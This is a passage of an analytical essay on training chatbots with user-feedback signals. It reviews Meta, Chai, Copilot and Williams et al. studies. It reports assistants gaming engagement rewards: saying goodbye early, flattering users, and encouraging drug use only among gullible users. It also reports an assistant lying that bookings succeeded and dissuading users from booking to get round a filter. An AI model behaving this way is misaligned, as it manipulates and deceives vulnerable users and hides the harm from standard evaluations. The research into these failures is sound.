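The aggressive version earned 28% more hearts than the baseline, too large a difference to be chance. The moderate version earned 9.7% more, but this result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.03 implies, because the calculation treats every message as independent even when one person sent several. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The answers did not get longer, but they were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks.

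The trained assistants' replies also contained more goodbyes. People often give a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The assistants ended conversations early and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye in reply after reply.

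The reward model was right that users would give more hearts. But farewells had been a sign of a good conversation, and training produced farewells without the good conversations. The assistant that received the most hearts was 16% less helpful than the baseline by the researchers' own scores. They suggest giving credit for hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but did not test this.

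They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to users coming back, but they report no figures on whether users of the three versions did come back. They warn that return visits are much harder to predict from an answer than hearts are. An assistant that says goodbye too soon might well earn more hearts even as users visit less often.

### Why another Meta team ranked answers instead

A different group at Meta decided against training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters users can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. The group also built models to predict user behaviour, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes.

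These predictions broadly agreed with the annotators about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues nevertheless judged them unsuitable as a direct reward, for four reasons:

- **Late credit.** Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. They wait for the final answer, so the model of thumbs favours long answers over useful questions.
- **Endings.** Thumbs-up often come at the end of a chat, among thanks and good wishes, so the model learns to reward flattery.
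- **Topic.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs widely between, say, romantic role-play and requests for images. The model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the topic, without judging the answer.
- **Earlier turns.** A user who was already happy three messages ago is likely to react well now, whatever the latest answer is like.

The second fault produced the goodbyes in Meta's other experiment. Training would also make the others worse. For example, if romantic role-play gets more thumbs-up ratings, an assistant could raise its score by steering conversations towards romance.

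They used the predictions for ranking instead. For each message from a user, existing models wrote several answers. Reward models scored them, with the predicted thumbs and continuations as additional scores, and the best answer went into the training data if its score was high enough. The next version learned to imitate these answers. If flattering answers score higher, ranking still favours them, but it can only pick from answers that existing models already write. Direct training can push a model further towards flattery at every step, towards answers that no existing model would have written.

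A mistake with version 12 had also made the team cautious. The reward model for users' conversations rated that version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but the one for conversations with internal testers did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released version 12 to some users, they spent slightly less time or effort on it than on the old version (a 2.9% fall in what the team calls engagement depth). The team concluded that it had trained too hard against an unreliable score, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. The main score in that case came from annotators' preferences, so the danger isn't limited to training on users' behaviour.

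User behaviour was still the goal. The team tested each new version on users for a week and measured how regularly and how much people used it. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both, by up to 8.8% for regularity and 19.4% for amount. Choosing among a few versions optimises a measure much less strongly than training on millions of scores, but over many rounds it pushes the model in the same direction. The published measures cover refusals, preachiness, repetition and much else, but not whether the characters benefited their users.

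### When return rewards dependence

Training on users' immediate responses can change how many people come back weeks later. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) tested this on Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters, by giving separate groups of new users chatbots with different reward models. Compared with no reward model, one that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation raised the number still using the app after 30 days by 12%. One that predicted whether the user would accept an answer without asking for another raised it by 25%, and one that combined the two raised it by 30%.

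The main objection to training on what users do is that people may return to an assistant because it has made them dependent on it or misled them. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a product can hold people's attention longer while benefiting them less. Cheng and colleagues describe how this effect could build up in chatbots. Flattery increases trust, people who trust an assistant use it more, and their positive feedback then trains it to flatter.

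Flattery doesn't always bring people back. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who felt manipulated by it and went on to use the chatbot only for practical tasks. But a company can still gain from flattery overall if it works on enough other users. If an assistant can tell the two groups apart, it can flatter only those who respond well and avoid driving the others away.

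An early experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), tested that last possibility by training a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users. These users were played by other AI models, which gave each conversation something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The trained model then talked to more simulated users, and the researchers repeated the process several times.

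The researchers chose situations in which users might reward bad behaviour. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs, while others were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time. Some asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail because of a technical error they couldn't see, and others asked about politics. The model started out behaving well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and telling people that failed bookings had gone through.

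At first, the model could win over every simulated user in this way, which is unrealistic. For the conversations about harmful habits, the researchers made only 2% of the users gullible and had the rest prefer honest advice. The model learned to encourage the harmful habits of the 2% and to advise everyone else properly.

Targeting can emerge even when very few users are gullible, because it still raises the average score. Suppose that the 2% of users who are gullible give 1 point for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and everyone else does the opposite. An assistant that always gives honest advice averages 0.96 points, while one that encourages only the gullible averages 1. The gain is small, but the other 98% score the assistant no lower, so training still favours targeting. The assistant only needs some clue about whom it is talking to. In the experiment, the clues were in descriptions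 of the users' personalities, and targeting still emerged when these did not say outright that a user was gullible.

The usual precautions worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When only 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

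The experiment shows what training can do if some users give this sort of feedback, but not how many real users do. The researchers simulated the users and chose situations where they expected trouble. They concede that one set-up was unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful step always had a good experience and rated the assistant better for it. Training also rewarded immediate approval, not return. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

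Rewarding an assistant when users come back could work better or worse than rewarding it for a thumbs-up. It discourages only the harms that users discover and blame on the assistant. It would discourage the assistant from lying about having booked a flight, because a user who arrives at the airport without a ticket won't come back. But it could encourage the assistant to excuse someone's drug use every evening, because that person may come back for months.

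Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few companies known to train on user feedback, including Chai. They say this training could have been the cause. There are only a few such cases, and no comparison with similar apps trained differently, so the pattern is little more than a reason to investigate.

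### Behaviour as a check

One reply to the objection is to keep users' behaviour out of the reward and use it to decide whether to release a model. The Copilot developers did this. In the last stage of training, their reward came from another AI model, which judged whether each suggestion was correct, necessary and complete. They then tested promising versions on randomly chosen programmers. To be released, a version had to achieve its purpose, such as showing suggestions faster, without a detectable fall in accepted code, kept code or repeated use.

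This removes the easiest route to the failures at Cursor and Meta, because the model is not rewarded for changing what users do. A company that tests enough versions can still choose one that games the check or scored well by chance. The Copilot developers tried 24 candidates on users. The last one reduced dismissed suggestions by 10%, but they acknowledge that the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the 12 measures they examined.

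Although the new system passed the check, people may have kept less text with it than with the old one. The best estimate was a 3.3% fall in the amount kept after 30 seconds, but the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 2%.

Another part of the reply is to ask people later whether the assistant helped them. The Copilot developers sent a questionnaire to about 200 of the heaviest users in an internal trial after they had used the new system for a week. Of the 25 who answered, 22 had noticed no difference in quality from earlier weeks, three thought it was better and none thought it was worse. The respondents knew they were in an experiment and had to compare the new system with their memory of the old one. A survey of the heaviest users is also unlikely to reach anyone who disliked the new version enough to stop using it.

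Researchers would learn more from a survey if they randomly assigned people to two versions of the assistant and, a month later, wrote to everyone who had started, including those who had stopped using it. They would remind each person of something they had used the assistant for and ask how it had turned out.

Return visits and later ratings are most useful together. If a new version brings users back more often but they rate its help lower a month later, the company should suspect habit or dependence. If users come back less often but later rate its help higher, they may be getting things done sooner. A company that looked only at visits would release the wrong version in both cases.

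A delayed survey would still miss some of the worst harm, such as false beliefs that users are grateful for. Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a small group. If an assistant harmed 2% of its users so badly that they lowered their ratings by two points on a five-point scale, the average would fall by only 0.04. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend closely examining suspicious conversations from training, which include the targeted users. Only the company that trained the model can do this, because outsiders don't have those conversations.
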